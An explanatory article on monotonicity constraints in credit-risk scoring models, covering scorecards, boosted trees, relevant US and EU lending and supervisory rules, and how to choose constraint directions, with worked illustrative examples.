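# Monotonicity constraints in credit-risk models: how they are built, what they guarantee and how to check it

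## Credit scoring, boosted trees and monotone functions

A monotonicity constraint is a rule, set before training, that a model's output may move in only one direction or stay level as one chosen input rises and all others stay fixed. Lenders use these constraints in credit-risk models, commonly to prevent the predicted risk from falling as the number of missed payments rises. In the scoring tables that lenders used for decades, an analyst could see when a score moved in the wrong direction and correct it. Newer models add up the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees, and in these the constraint has to be built into training.

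A probability of default (PD) model estimates the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a set period, using what the lender knows about the applicant, such as past payments, debts and the age of the oldest account. The lender uses the estimate to approve, refuse or price the loan. The model is trained on past loans with known outcomes, so someone must first decide what counts as default. For the model in the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), a borrower was "bad" if any account went 90 days past due, or ended in bankruptcy, repossession, charge-off or collection, within 18 months.

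### The points scorecard

Bill Fair and Earl Isaac built the first commercial scoring systems in 1958, for a finance company in St. Louis. By the end of the 1970s most of the largest American banks, finance companies and card issuers had one. The classic form is a table that divides each input into ranges and assigns points to each range. Credit utilization, the share of a credit limit in use, might have the ranges below 50 percent, 50 to 90 percent and above 90 percent. An applicant's score is the sum of their points. A typical model has eight to fifteen inputs, according to industry sources that the Federal Reserve Board consulted.

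The points usually come from a logistic regression, which works on the log-odds of default. If p is the probability of default, the log-odds are ln(p/(1−p)): a PD of 10 percent gives about −2.2, a PD of 50 percent gives 0. Log-odds can take any value, so a model can add up as many contributions as it likes and still convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The regression has the form

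ln(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d

and a one-unit rise in xⱼ, with the rest held fixed, changes the log-odds by exactly βⱼ. Points are the same quantity on a friendlier scale. The online textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* gives the multiplier as PDO/ln 2, where PDO is the number of points that doubles the odds. Most lenders also turn the scale round, so that a high score means low risk.

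Suppose the utilization rows of such a table assign 60 points below 50 percent, 35 points from 50 to 90 percent, and 40 points above 90 percent. The last row is out of order, because an applicant who has used 95 percent of a credit limit gets five points more than one who has used 70 percent. Utilization enters the sum only once, so this difference is the same whatever else is in an applicant's file. Reading the three rows is therefore enough to find the error for all applicants, and merging the two upper ranges fixes it.

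Repairs like this were routine. Szepannek (2020), in *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring*, describes how software proposes the ranges, or bins, and an analyst then checks and adjusts them variable by variable. This takes a lot of time, but it keeps the effects plausible and helps to expose bias in the sample. Many builders also replace each bin with its weight of evidence, the logarithm of the ratio of the bin's share of all defaulters to its share of all non-defaulters. The regression then fits a single coefficient for the whole input, so the points must follow the order of the bins' default rates or exactly reverse it, and only the coefficient's sign needs checking. The default rates may still rise and fall as the input increases, which is why some of the packages that Szepannek reviews can merge bins until the rates only rise or only fall.

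The Federal Reserve Board automated the same practice for its own model, which it estimated on 200,437 people. Its procedure kept splitting each input into finer ranges as long as the split was statistically significant, and rejected any split that broke the order. If borrowers whose oldest account was at least four years old had an average performance of 0.5, the procedure would not divide the remaining borrowers into a youngest group below 0.5 and a middle group above it, since performance would then rise and fall again with account age. Because a regression weighs correlated inputs jointly, its weights can still be in a different order from the raw rates, so the staff combined some ranges a second time to put the weights in order. In a footnote, the Board lists monotonicity among the constraints developers use to keep a scorecard reasonable.

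### Trees, and sums of trees

A decision tree sorts applicants by comparing one input with a threshold at each branching. The result determines which branch the applicant follows, until they reach an end point called a leaf. Each leaf has a number, called the leaf value. A single small tree is easy to read, but its predictions are crude because all applicants in the same leaf get the same one.

Gradient boosting adds many such trees together. In the formulation of Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, the paper that introduced one of the most widely used boosting programs, the prediction for an applicant x is

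f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f_K(x)

where f_k(x) is the value of the leaf in which x lands in tree k. Training builds the trees in sequence, each one fitted to the errors left by those before it. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the sum is a log-odds.

A boosted model and a scorecard are both sums on the same scale. A scorecard has one term per input, while in a boosted model debt may appear in hundreds of branchings, often in combination with other inputs. Much of the extra accuracy comes from these combinations, because the effect of debt can depend on payment history. A boosted model therefore has no single row that shows the effect of debt, as a scorecard does.

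A made-up model with a starting value of −2.00 and three trees is enough to show the trouble:

- Tree 1 adds −0.40 if the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is 30 percent or less, and +0.30 if it is higher.
- Tree 2 adds −0.20 for an applicant with no missed payments, and +0.60 for anyone else.
- Tree 3 adds +0.10 if the ratio is 45 percent or less. Above 45 percent it adds −0.35 for an applicant with no missed payments and +0.40 for anyone else.

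An applicant with a ratio of 40 percent and no missed payments gets −2.00 + 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.10 = −1.80, a PD of 14.2 percent. If the ratio rises to 50 percent, the sum becomes −2.00 + 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.35 = −2.25, a PD of 9.5 percent, so the predicted risk falls even though the applicant has more debt.

| Debt-to-income ratio | PD, no missed payments | PD, one or more missed payments |
|---|---|---|
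| 20% | 7.6% | 15.4% |
| 40% | 14.2% | 26.9% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 33.2% |

The training worked as designed. Chen and Guestrin minimize prediction error plus a penalty on tree complexity, and neither term constrains the direction of a feature's effect. If the data contain a few dozen heavily indebted borrowers with clean records, and nearly all of them repaid, a leaf with a negative value reduces the error. Those borrowers may have been lucky, or loan officers may have lent to them because of savings that the data do not record. The algorithm cannot distinguish these cases from a real effect of debt.

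Sometimes the dip is real, as in an example in *Monotonic Constraints*, a page of XGBoost's documentation. The simulated response rises with one input and falls with another, with a wave added to both trends. The unconstrained model reproduces the trends and the wave, while the constrained model keeps only the trends, even though the wave is part of the true relationship.

### Monotone in one input

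A function f is monotone increasing in input j if, for all x and x′ that agree in every input except possibly the j-th,

xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

For a decreasing function, the second inequality is reversed. In credit scoring, f is the predicted risk, and x and x′ are two applications that are identical except for, say, the debt-to-income ratio. The application with the higher ratio must not receive the lower predicted risk. The constraint is the same whether f is the log-odds or the PD, because one always rises with the other.

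"For all" covers every combination of inputs that the model could receive, including those that no applicant has yet presented. A rising average is a much weaker condition, as the made-up model shows. If half of all applicants have missed a payment, the average PD is 11.5 percent at a ratio of 20 percent, 20.5 percent at 40 percent and 21.4 percent at 50 percent. A chart of this average rises throughout, but for half of the applicants the PD falls by a third between ratios of 40 and 50 percent. A single pair of inputs with such a fall is a counterexample, which makes the claim of monotonicity false.

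Because the inputs must "agree elsewhere", the definition compares an application only with an altered copy of itself, whereas two real applicants nearly always differ in several respects. A borrower with more debt can therefore receive a lower PD than one with less if something else in the file, such as a longer clean record, accounts for it. A borrower who takes out another loan also tends to change several inputs at once, including the debt ratio, the number of accounts and the age of the newest account.

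Research on ordered classification often starts from a broader rule that compares cases on all inputs at once. *Label Noise Filtering Techniques to Improve Monotonic Classification* (2018) gives the example of two companies: if one is at least as good as the other on every financial indicator, the weaker company must not get the better rating. If each company is ahead on some indicator, the two are incomparable and the rule does not constrain their ratings. A model that is monotone in each input separately also satisfies the broader rule, because one can change the inputs one at a time and chain the inequalities. If the lender has constrained only some inputs, this argument works only for pairs with equal values on all the unconstrained inputs.

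The ≤ signs make this weak monotonicity. Strict monotonicity would require the risk to rise whenever the input does. A sum of finitely many trees cannot be strictly monotone in a continuous input, because its output is flat between thresholds. In the made-up model, for example, ratios of 31 and 44 percent give the same result. A model that ignores an input is also weakly monotone in it. An increasing constraint on missed payments therefore prevents the model from lowering the predicted risk for a missed payment, but does not guarantee that the model will raise it.

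### Three measures of performance

Whether a constraint makes a model worse depends on the measure. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-defaulter; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap, at any cut-off score, between the percentages of defaulters and non-defaulters who score below it. It ranges from 0 to 100. The Federal Reserve Board reported 73.0 for its model as a whole but 53.4 among people with several accounts and no serious blemish, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which population it describes.

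Both of these depend only on how the model ranks applicants. If a model's PDs were all small, doubling them would leave its AUC unchanged but misprice every loan. The Brier score reflects such errors because it is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, with 1 for default and 0 for repayment. Lower is better. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) uses the AUC and the Brier score to compare constrained with unconstrained credit models.

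### From isotonic regression to a software setting

Long before boosting, statisticians used isotonic regression for a single ordered input. It finds the non-decreasing sequence closest to a set of observations. If four equally large groups have default rates of 2, 5, 4 and 9 percent, the method pools the second and third because they are out of order, and returns 2, 4.5, 4.5 and 9 percent. An analyst who merges two neighbouring scorecard bins because their default rates are out of order does the same thing by hand. *Optimal binning* (2020) replaced this manual work with a mathematical program that selects the bins subject to constraints, including the direction of the trend.

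Applying the idea to trees took more work, because a tree mixes inputs. The survey *Monotonic classification* (2018) lists several attempts, beginning with Ben-David's, which added a measure of non-monotonicity to ID3, a classical tree-growing algorithm. Another method adds samples to the nodes so that the finished tree is monotone.

Boosting libraries let users set monotonicity constraints in one line of code. In XGBoost, the list (1, −1) makes the prediction increasing in the first input and decreasing in the second, while a zero leaves an input unconstrained. LightGBM, CatBoost and scikit-learn offer the same option, which scikit-learn illustrates in *Monotonic Constraints*. Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020), in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*, proposed two new methods for LightGBM that lost less accuracy than the one it then used.

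A lender could instead leave the model unconstrained and explain its outputs afterwards, for instance with SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. The textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* contrasts how the two approaches fail. When a scorecard is wrong, one can point to the row at fault. An explanation computed after training only approximates the model, so it can be wrong even when the model is right. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose case Koklev summarizes, concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can interpret directly. Practitioners who favour boosted trees reply that the added accuracy reduces losses, and that regulators accept validated explanations.

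A monotone boosted model fits neither camp neatly. It may have hundreds of trees that nobody will read, yet its monotonicity is supposed to hold for all inputs. Does building this property into the model establish more than an explanation added afterwards, and if so, what?

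## What lending law and bank supervisors require

In the United States, neither the federal rule on explaining credit refusals nor the current guidance on bank models mentions monotonicity, although model builders often say that regulators require it. The rule requires accurate reasons for a refusal, and the guidance recommends a critical review of the model. Lenders have inferred from the two that models should be monotone. The rule binds every lender within its scope, whereas the guidance describes what bank examiners regard as sound practice.

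### Reasons for a refusal

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending. It also entitles applicants to the reasons when a lender turns them down, closes their account, worsens its terms or refuses to raise a credit limit. The lender announces such a decision in an adverse action notice, which either states the reasons or tells the applicant how to get them. After receiving a complete application, the lender has 30 days to send its decision.

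Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be "specific" and to indicate the "principal reason(s)" for the decision (section 1002.9(b)(2)). A lender cannot comply by citing its internal policies or the applicant's failure to reach a passing score. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, covers scoring models in its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*. Under this interpretation, a lender that refuses credit because of a score may disclose only factors that the system actually scored, and may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. The lender can choose how many reasons to give, though the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

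The lender must disclose a principal reason even if its link to creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The CFPB's example is "age of automobile". The lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. These comments suggest that the rule isn't meant to keep unintuitive relationships out of scoring models, because they allow factors that puzzle applicants and don't require the lender to state the direction of an effect.

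The reasons must also come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If an application passes the scoring stage but a loan officer refuses it, the lender must give reasons from the officer's review. If an automatic rule causes the refusal, such as a rule against bankruptcies, the lender must name the bankruptcy. A constraint on the scoring model does not affect either kind of refusal.

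A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries is one of them. The CFPB does not accept this list as a substitute for the reasons ECOA requires, because the lender may have refused the loan for something the credit score does not include.

The CFPB names two acceptable methods of selecting reasons from a score. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for that factor, and the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The lender can take the average over applicants whose total scores were at or slightly above the passing score, or over all applicants.

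The choice of comparison group can change the main reason given for a refusal. Suppose a refused applicant earned 20 points for credit utilization and 30 for the age of the oldest account. Applicants who barely passed averaged 45 and 40 points on these factors, while all applicants averaged 35 and 50. The applicant's larger shortfall is in utilization when compared with those who barely passed (25 points against 10), but in account age when compared with all applicants (20 points against 15). Either factor could therefore come first in a lawful notice. The CFPB also accepts any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either comparison. Lenders that use boosted trees depend on this allowance because these models don't assign separate points to each factor, so lenders need a method for dividing the score among the factors.

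### Two circulars and their withdrawal

The CFPB twice explained how these requirements apply to machine learning. Its Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), dealt with lenders whose algorithms were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. The agency said these lenders still had to give specific and accurate reasons, so they could not use an algorithm that prevented them from doing so, and that failing to understand their own methods was no defence.

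In an endnote to the circular, the CFPB observed that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, "which may not be possible with less interpretable models". The agency came no closer to addressing the choice between constraining a model and explaining it afterwards. Its warning is about unverified explanations, and it applies to monotone models too, because a lender with several hundred monotone trees still needs some method to work out which factors contributed most to a refusal.

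Circular 2023-03 was about the sample notices in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons for denying credit. In many circumstances, lenders that use AI or complex models cannot rely on that checklist, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's summary of the circular, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB withdrew both in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), a notice of 12 May 2025 that covered 67 guidance documents (SBA Office of Advocacy, *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions*, 2025). The agency said it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It also said it was cutting back its enforcement and saw no reliance on the old documents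 that would justify keeping them. It did not specifically criticize either circular in the notice, and it described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

The regulation and its official interpretation still bind lenders. Much of the withdrawn 2022 circular consisted of quotations from them, including a comment on the sample forms that remains in effect. Under that comment, a lender does not comply by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor" if the listed reasons are not the factors actually used. Lenders and examiners no longer have the CFPB's application of the rules to machine learning or its warning about post-hoc explanations.

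The amendments to Regulation B in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* concern disparate impact (neutral practices with unequal effects on protected groups), the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. They took effect on 21 July 2026, although a lawsuit seeks to overturn them, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*. In August the official interpretation of section 1002.9 still contained all the comments described above.

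The wording of the rules is more certain than their enforcement. In its withdrawal notice, the CFPB points to other agencies with overlapping powers, including the Federal Trade Commission, the Department of Justice, the bank regulators and the states. Better Markets (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, urged regulators to enforce the existing notice rules and not to accept complexity as an excuse.

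Some states are adding their own duties. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers the data that the AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct errors, as Crosman reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026). The state's implementing rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Monotonicity constraints do not correct errors in an applicant's data.

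### From accurate reasons to monotone models

The argument that Regulation B implicitly requires monotonicity starts from the wording of the notices lenders send. Lenders usually choose from standard reason codes, many of which have a direction, such as "too many recent delinquencies". The regulation's own sample form includes "excessive obligations in relation to income". A lender that uses such a phrase says more than the regulation requires, but the phrase must still be accurate.

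With an unconstrained model, the reason a lender gives for refusing an applicant may be false. Suppose a lender uses the made-up model of three trees and refuses anyone whose PD is above 10 percent. Because the model's PD dips as debt rises, an applicant with no missed payments is refused at a debt-to-income ratio of 40 percent but would be approved at 50 percent. If the lender looks for reasons by comparing the refused applicant with approved applicants at 50 percent, it will identify the debt ratio as the reason. But "excessive obligations" would be false, because the refused applicant has less debt relative to income than the approved applicants.

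An increasing constraint rules this out. Suppose that an applicant's predicted risk would fall if the lender replaced only the applicant's debt ratio with that of the comparison group. If the model is increasing in the ratio, the applicant's ratio must be higher than the group's, because raising it could not have reduced the risk. The direction in the reason code is therefore correct for every applicant, and the lender does not have to check each case. Methods that measure a factor's contribution by averaging over many combinations of inputs need a separate argument.

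This is a good reason to constrain a model, but not a legal requirement to do so. The lender could omit the direction and write only "debt-to-income ratio". It could also keep an unconstrained model and test, for each refusal, whether the direction in the reason code is right. Monotonicity is sufficient but not necessary for an accurate direction, and it doesn't determine which factors were the principal ones.

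### Guidance on model risk

Bank supervisors have a different concern about the same model. A bank can lose money if it relies on wrong estimates, which they call model risk. From April 2011 the main American text on model risk was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve developed jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017.

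On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, with the cover letter *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued the same guidance as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). In that bulletin, the OCC also rescinded its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which dealt with scorecards much more directly than the general guidance that remains.

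The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banking organizations with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also matter to smaller ones whose models are unusually complex or widespread. The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act with some independence). According to a footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, the principles do apply to other AI models, so they cover a boosted-tree PD model at a large bank. Better Markets wants the agencies to reverse the exclusion because it leaves banks to govern the least understood systems themselves. The guidance does not cover lenders that are not banking organizations, but Regulation B still applies to them.

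On conceptual soundness, the agencies recommend that reviewers assess and document how the bank designed a model, including its assumptions and qualitative judgments. They recognize that studying the theory behind a model is not always practical, and that "interpretability measures" or benchmarking against other models may work better for some models. The guidance does not define interpretability measures. A bank could present a monotonicity constraint as an interpretability measure, but it could equally present SHAP values, and the guidance favours neither.

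A reviewer can also use the guidance to question a constraint. An analyst who decides before training that more credit inquiries can only mean more risk has built an expert judgment into the model. Where a design relies substantially on such judgments, the agencies suggest comparing the model's outputs with real outcomes to assess the judgments. They also list comparing alternative assumptions as a possible test, which a bank could do by training an unconstrained version of a monotone model on the same data and examining the applicants for whom the two give different results. The same principles apply to a vendor's assurance that a purchased model is monotone, even when the vendor withholds the code.

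The agencies state that the guidance in SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. A footnote adds that supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. A bank that removes its monotonicity constraints therefore does not breach the guidance, but it violates Regulation B if it then gives false reasons in its adverse action notices.

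### Examiners and "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026 the OCC gave its examiners a separate framework for reviewing banks' use of "super intelligence". The OCC (2026) uses this term for the technologies previously known as artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential, following the wording of a recent executive order. The framework covers credit decisions, but in its first footnote the OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic systems and refers to Bulletin 2026-13 for the rest. A conventional boosted-tree model therefore stays mainly under the April guidance.

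The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the OCC's framework is for examiners and creates no new expectations for banks. A bank may consider explainability, among other factors, when it classifies a system's risk. The OCC also notes that using the technology does not change a bank's legal obligations, though the technology's opacity may make an outcome harder to explain.

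Better Markets found the OCC's AI guidance too weak. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports the group's criticism that the framework leaves out the risk of a model rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, and the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible. Morrison Foerster's summary suggests that the OCC touched on both subjects, but only in optional terms. Boards "may" set a risk appetite and name accountable executives, and a bank "may" consider compliance during design. The group is right that this gives applicants no protection. It has separately called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models.

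The Federal Reserve warned that month that rent and employment records used in underwriting can act as proxies for unfair lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). A monotone model can use a proxy as readily as any other model. In a speech on 16 November, Governor Michael Barr discussed AI's risks to trading and cybersecurity, among other areas, as Reuters reported in *Fed’s Barr warns of AI risks to financial system* (2026). These remarks also had little to do with the shape of a model.

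### European rules

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice applied this right to credit scoring on 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

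The Court held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

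Monotonicity makes such an answer simpler. With everything else in the file fixed, a monotone model approves debt ratios up to a single threshold and refuses those above it, so the lender can answer by giving the threshold. In the made-up model, an accurate answer to the refused applicant would be that the lender approves ratios up to 30 percent, refuses those between 30 and 45 percent, and approves those above 45 percent. The applicant could understand that answer, but few lenders would want to send it. The Court did not require any particular type of model.

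The closest European counterpart to a monotonicity rule is Article 179 of the Capital Requirements Regulation. Large banks can use their own PD estimates to calculate how much capital they must hold, which is called the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, and Article 179 requires these estimates to be "plausible and intuitive". The European Banking Authority's *Discussion Paper on Machine Learning for IRB Models* (2021) discusses what this means for machine learning. It recommends that banks analyse how each input relates to the output with the other inputs held constant, and check that the relationship makes economic sense. It also advises against added complexity unless it significantly improves predictive power.

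A monotonicity constraint is an obvious way to satisfy the first of these recommendations when an input has a clear economic direction. It is less suitable for an input such as a company's growth rate, where both very low and very high values can plausibly mean more risk. The "plausible and intuitive" requirement allows a curve that falls and then rises. It applies only to capital models, so a lender that uses a score just to approve loans is not subject to it.

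The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. Providers of such systems will have duties on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). For credit scoring, they will now apply from 2 December 2027. They cover how a provider builds and supervises a system, but do not prescribe how its output must respond to an input.

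### Where a constraint helps

A monotonicity constraint helps most when a lender has to describe the effect of a single input, and it does not help with most of the lender's other legal and supervisory duties.

| Duty | Legal force | Contribution of a monotonicity constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, specific reasons (Regulation B) | Binding | Makes the direction in a reason code correct, but does not identify the principal reasons |
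| Only factors actually scored, with no principal reason omitted (Regulation B) | Binding | None |
| No discrimination (ECOA) | Binding | None in itself |
| Review of conceptual soundness (SR 26-2) | Guidance | Gives reviewers a precise property to check and a judgment to challenge |
| Comparison with outcomes, monitoring (SR 26-2) | Guidance | None; the constraint itself needs testing |
| Meaningful information about the logic (GDPR) | Binding | Reduces the effect of an input on approval to one threshold |
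| Plausible and intuitive estimates (EU capital rules) | Binding for capital models | Direct support, where the economic direction is clear |
| Data quality, logging, human oversight (AI Act) | Binding from 2 December 2027 | None |

There is no official list of directions for monotonicity constraints. Regulation B, however, prohibits a scoring system from counting old age against an applicant. For debt, account age, inquiries and nearly everything else in a credit file, the lender has to choose the direction and be able to defend it.

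## Choosing which inputs to constrain and in which direction

A constraint is an assumption that the lender makes before training, and the training can't correct it if it is wrong. When Koklev deliberately reversed every direction, the models lost far more accuracy than with the intended ones. Koklev had chosen the intended directions for five public datasets on the basis of economic reasoning, earlier research, evidence from the training data and a check of how each column was coded. A lender can work in much the same way:

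1. List every input with its definition, its units and all the codes it can take.
2. State the economic reason for a direction, assuming that the other inputs stay fixed.
3. Check the direction on the training data only.
4. Check that the numeric codes follow the economic order.
5. Leave the input free if the reason or the evidence is ambiguous.
6. Document the choice for the validator.

Choosing the directions from the training data alone keeps the test loans independent of that choice, so the analyst can still use them to measure how the model performs on unseen loans.

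### Koklev's 63 constraints

| Dataset | Inputs | Constrained | Increasing | Decreasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club (peer-to-peer loans) | 8 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| German Credit | 20 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Taiwan credit cards | 23 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Polish bankruptcies | 64 | 41 | 5 | 36 |

Half of the 125 inputs have a constraint. The share is highest for the Polish data, which consist of ratios from company accounts. Most of these ratios measure profitability, liquidity or efficiency, and a higher value is better for the lender. The five increasing constraints are on ratios of debts or costs. For Lending Club, Koklev requires that predicted risk never rise with income or the FICO score (a widely used American credit score), and never fall with the debt-to-income ratio.

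Few analysts would dispute those three, but the case for some of the others is weaker. Koklev takes longer residence at the same address as a sign of stability, so in the model for the German data it can lower the predicted risk but never raise it. That may have been a fair assumption for the borrowers in the data, who took out their loans between 1973 and 1975, but a lender today would want more recent evidence for it.

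Koklev's increasing constraint on the credit limit in the Taiwanese data looks like a mistake. Koklev justifies it by saying that larger limits mean greater exposure. But exposure determines how much the bank loses when a customer defaults, while a PD model estimates how likely the default is. Hall (2017), in a tutorial notebook on the same data, reports a correlation of −0.15 between limit and default, stronger than for any other input except the repayment records. Banks presumably give high limits to customers they trust. The constraint prevents the model from predicting a lower risk for a higher limit, so the model loses most of this input's predictive value.

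### Direction alone and direction with the rest held fixed

A correlation describes how risk differs between people with low and high values of an input, who usually differ in other ways as well. A monotonicity constraint applies to two applications that are identical in everything else. The two directions can be opposite, as in this made-up set of 2,000 borrowers:

| | Few credit cards | Many credit cards |
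|---|---|---|
| Low card debt | 4% of 800 default | 3% of 200 default |
| High card debt | 12% of 200 default | 10% of 800 default |
| All borrowers | 5.6% of 1,000 default | 8.6% of 1,000 default |

Borrowers with many cards default more often overall, because most of them have high debts. Among borrowers with similar debts, those with many cards default less often, perhaps because several lenders have already vetted them. In symbols, if t is the number of cards and z the level of debt,

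P(default | t) = Σ_z P(default | t, z) · P(z | t).

A change in t alters both factors. The constraint governs only the first, whereas the correlation also picks up the second.

An analyst who looks only at the bottom row will set an increasing constraint on the number of cards. If debt is also an input, the model can't learn that more cards mean less risk at a given level of debt. Its best option is to ignore the number of cards and predict 3.8 percent for everyone with low debt and 10.4 percent for everyone with high debt. If debt is not an input, the increasing constraint is correct. The right direction therefore depends on the other inputs, so an analyst who adds or drops one has to check the constraint directions of the inputs correlated with it.

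The Taiwanese bill amounts may be a real example of this. Hall finds that larger bills go with slightly fewer defaults. Customers with high limits can run up large bills, and they are also safer. With the limit held fixed, a larger bill means that the customer has used more of it, so one would expect a higher risk. Hall nevertheless constrains the predicted risk to decrease with each of the six bill amounts, while Koklev leaves them unconstrained.

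The simplest check is to split the training data into groups that are similar on the correlated inputs, as in the table, but with many inputs the groups soon become too small. Koklev suggests training an unconstrained model first and plotting individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, each of which shows how the prediction for one applicant changes as a single input varies. These curves need some care when inputs are correlated, because they can pass through combinations of values that hardly any borrowers have.

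### Codes, categories and missing values

The right direction for a constraint depends on how both the input and the outcome are coded, because the constraint acts on the numbers in a column, whatever they stand for. In a home-equity loan example from SAS, a software company, 1 stands for a bad loan and 0 for a good one. The SAS boosting procedure predicts the first value, 0, unless the analyst specifies otherwise, so the analyst has to write "decreasing" to make the predicted risk of default rise with the debt-to-income ratio. The example also tries a single direction for all numeric inputs, but either direction gives the wrong curve for one of two inputs, the debt-to-income ratio or the age of the oldest account.

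In the Taiwanese data, the documented repayment codes are −1 for paying on time and 1 to 9 for months of delay. The columns also contain −2 and 0, which Hall's list of codes does not explain, and at least a quarter of customers have a 0 for the most recent month. Koklev's increasing constraint places customers with a 0 between those who paid on time and those one month late, which is sensible if 0 means that the customer paid the minimum and carried the rest forward. The constraint also treats customers with a −2 as safer than those who used the card and paid on time, which is less obviously right if −2 means that the customer didn't use the card.

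Education in the same data is ordered from 1 for graduate school to 3 for high school, but 4 means "others" and the column contains values from 0 to 6. Marital status, coded 1 for married, 2 for single and 3 for others, has no natural order. Koklev constrains predicted default risk to increase with both codes, despite stating that categorical variables lack a natural order and are left unconstrained. Koklev justifies the marital status constraint by saying that single people and others default more often than married people. The correlation Hall reports between marital status and default is slight, at −0.02, and has the opposite sign.

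Software does little to stop an analyst from constraining a categorical variable by mistake. DataRobot, for example, accepts constraints only on numeric variable types, but a category stored as 1, 2 and 3 looks numeric. An analyst can instead give each category its own yes-or-no column and constrain only the columns with a clear meaning, such as "has a guarantor".

The German credit data show that a dataset's documentation can mislead. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* says that Strathclyde University turned several ordered categories into integers for the numeric version. In a SAS list of codes for this dataset, savings run from 1 for under 100 marks to 4 for 1,000 marks or more, but 5 means "unknown/no savings account". A decreasing constraint on that column would treat people with no known savings as the safest. The list may also be wrong, since the UCI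 Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version, warns of "severe errors in the coding information" of the widely used original.

In the corrected version, the instalment rate and the length of residence are both ordered bands. Koklev constrains both and describes the instalment rate as a percentage of disposable income. An increasing constraint on a band number has the intended effect only if the bands run from the lightest burden to the heaviest, so an analyst has to check their order in the corrected code table first. The credit amounts have gone through an unknown monotone transformation. If it reverses the order of the amounts, it reverses the constraint, but an order-preserving transformation does no harm, because a model that is increasing in the logarithm of an amount is also increasing in the amount.

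Missing values are harder, because a blank has no place in the order. Under a decreasing constraint on income, a lender who replaces blank incomes with zero puts everyone who skipped the question among the riskiest applicants. Filling in the average puts them in the middle. For "months since the last missed payment", entering zero for people who have never missed one would make the best borrowers look like the worst. It is usually safer to keep the blank and add a yes-or-no column that records why the value is missing. Boosted-tree programs then use the data to set which branch the blanks follow, and the constraint on income does not determine how applicants with a blank income rank against those who gave a figure.

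### Inputs whose effect bends

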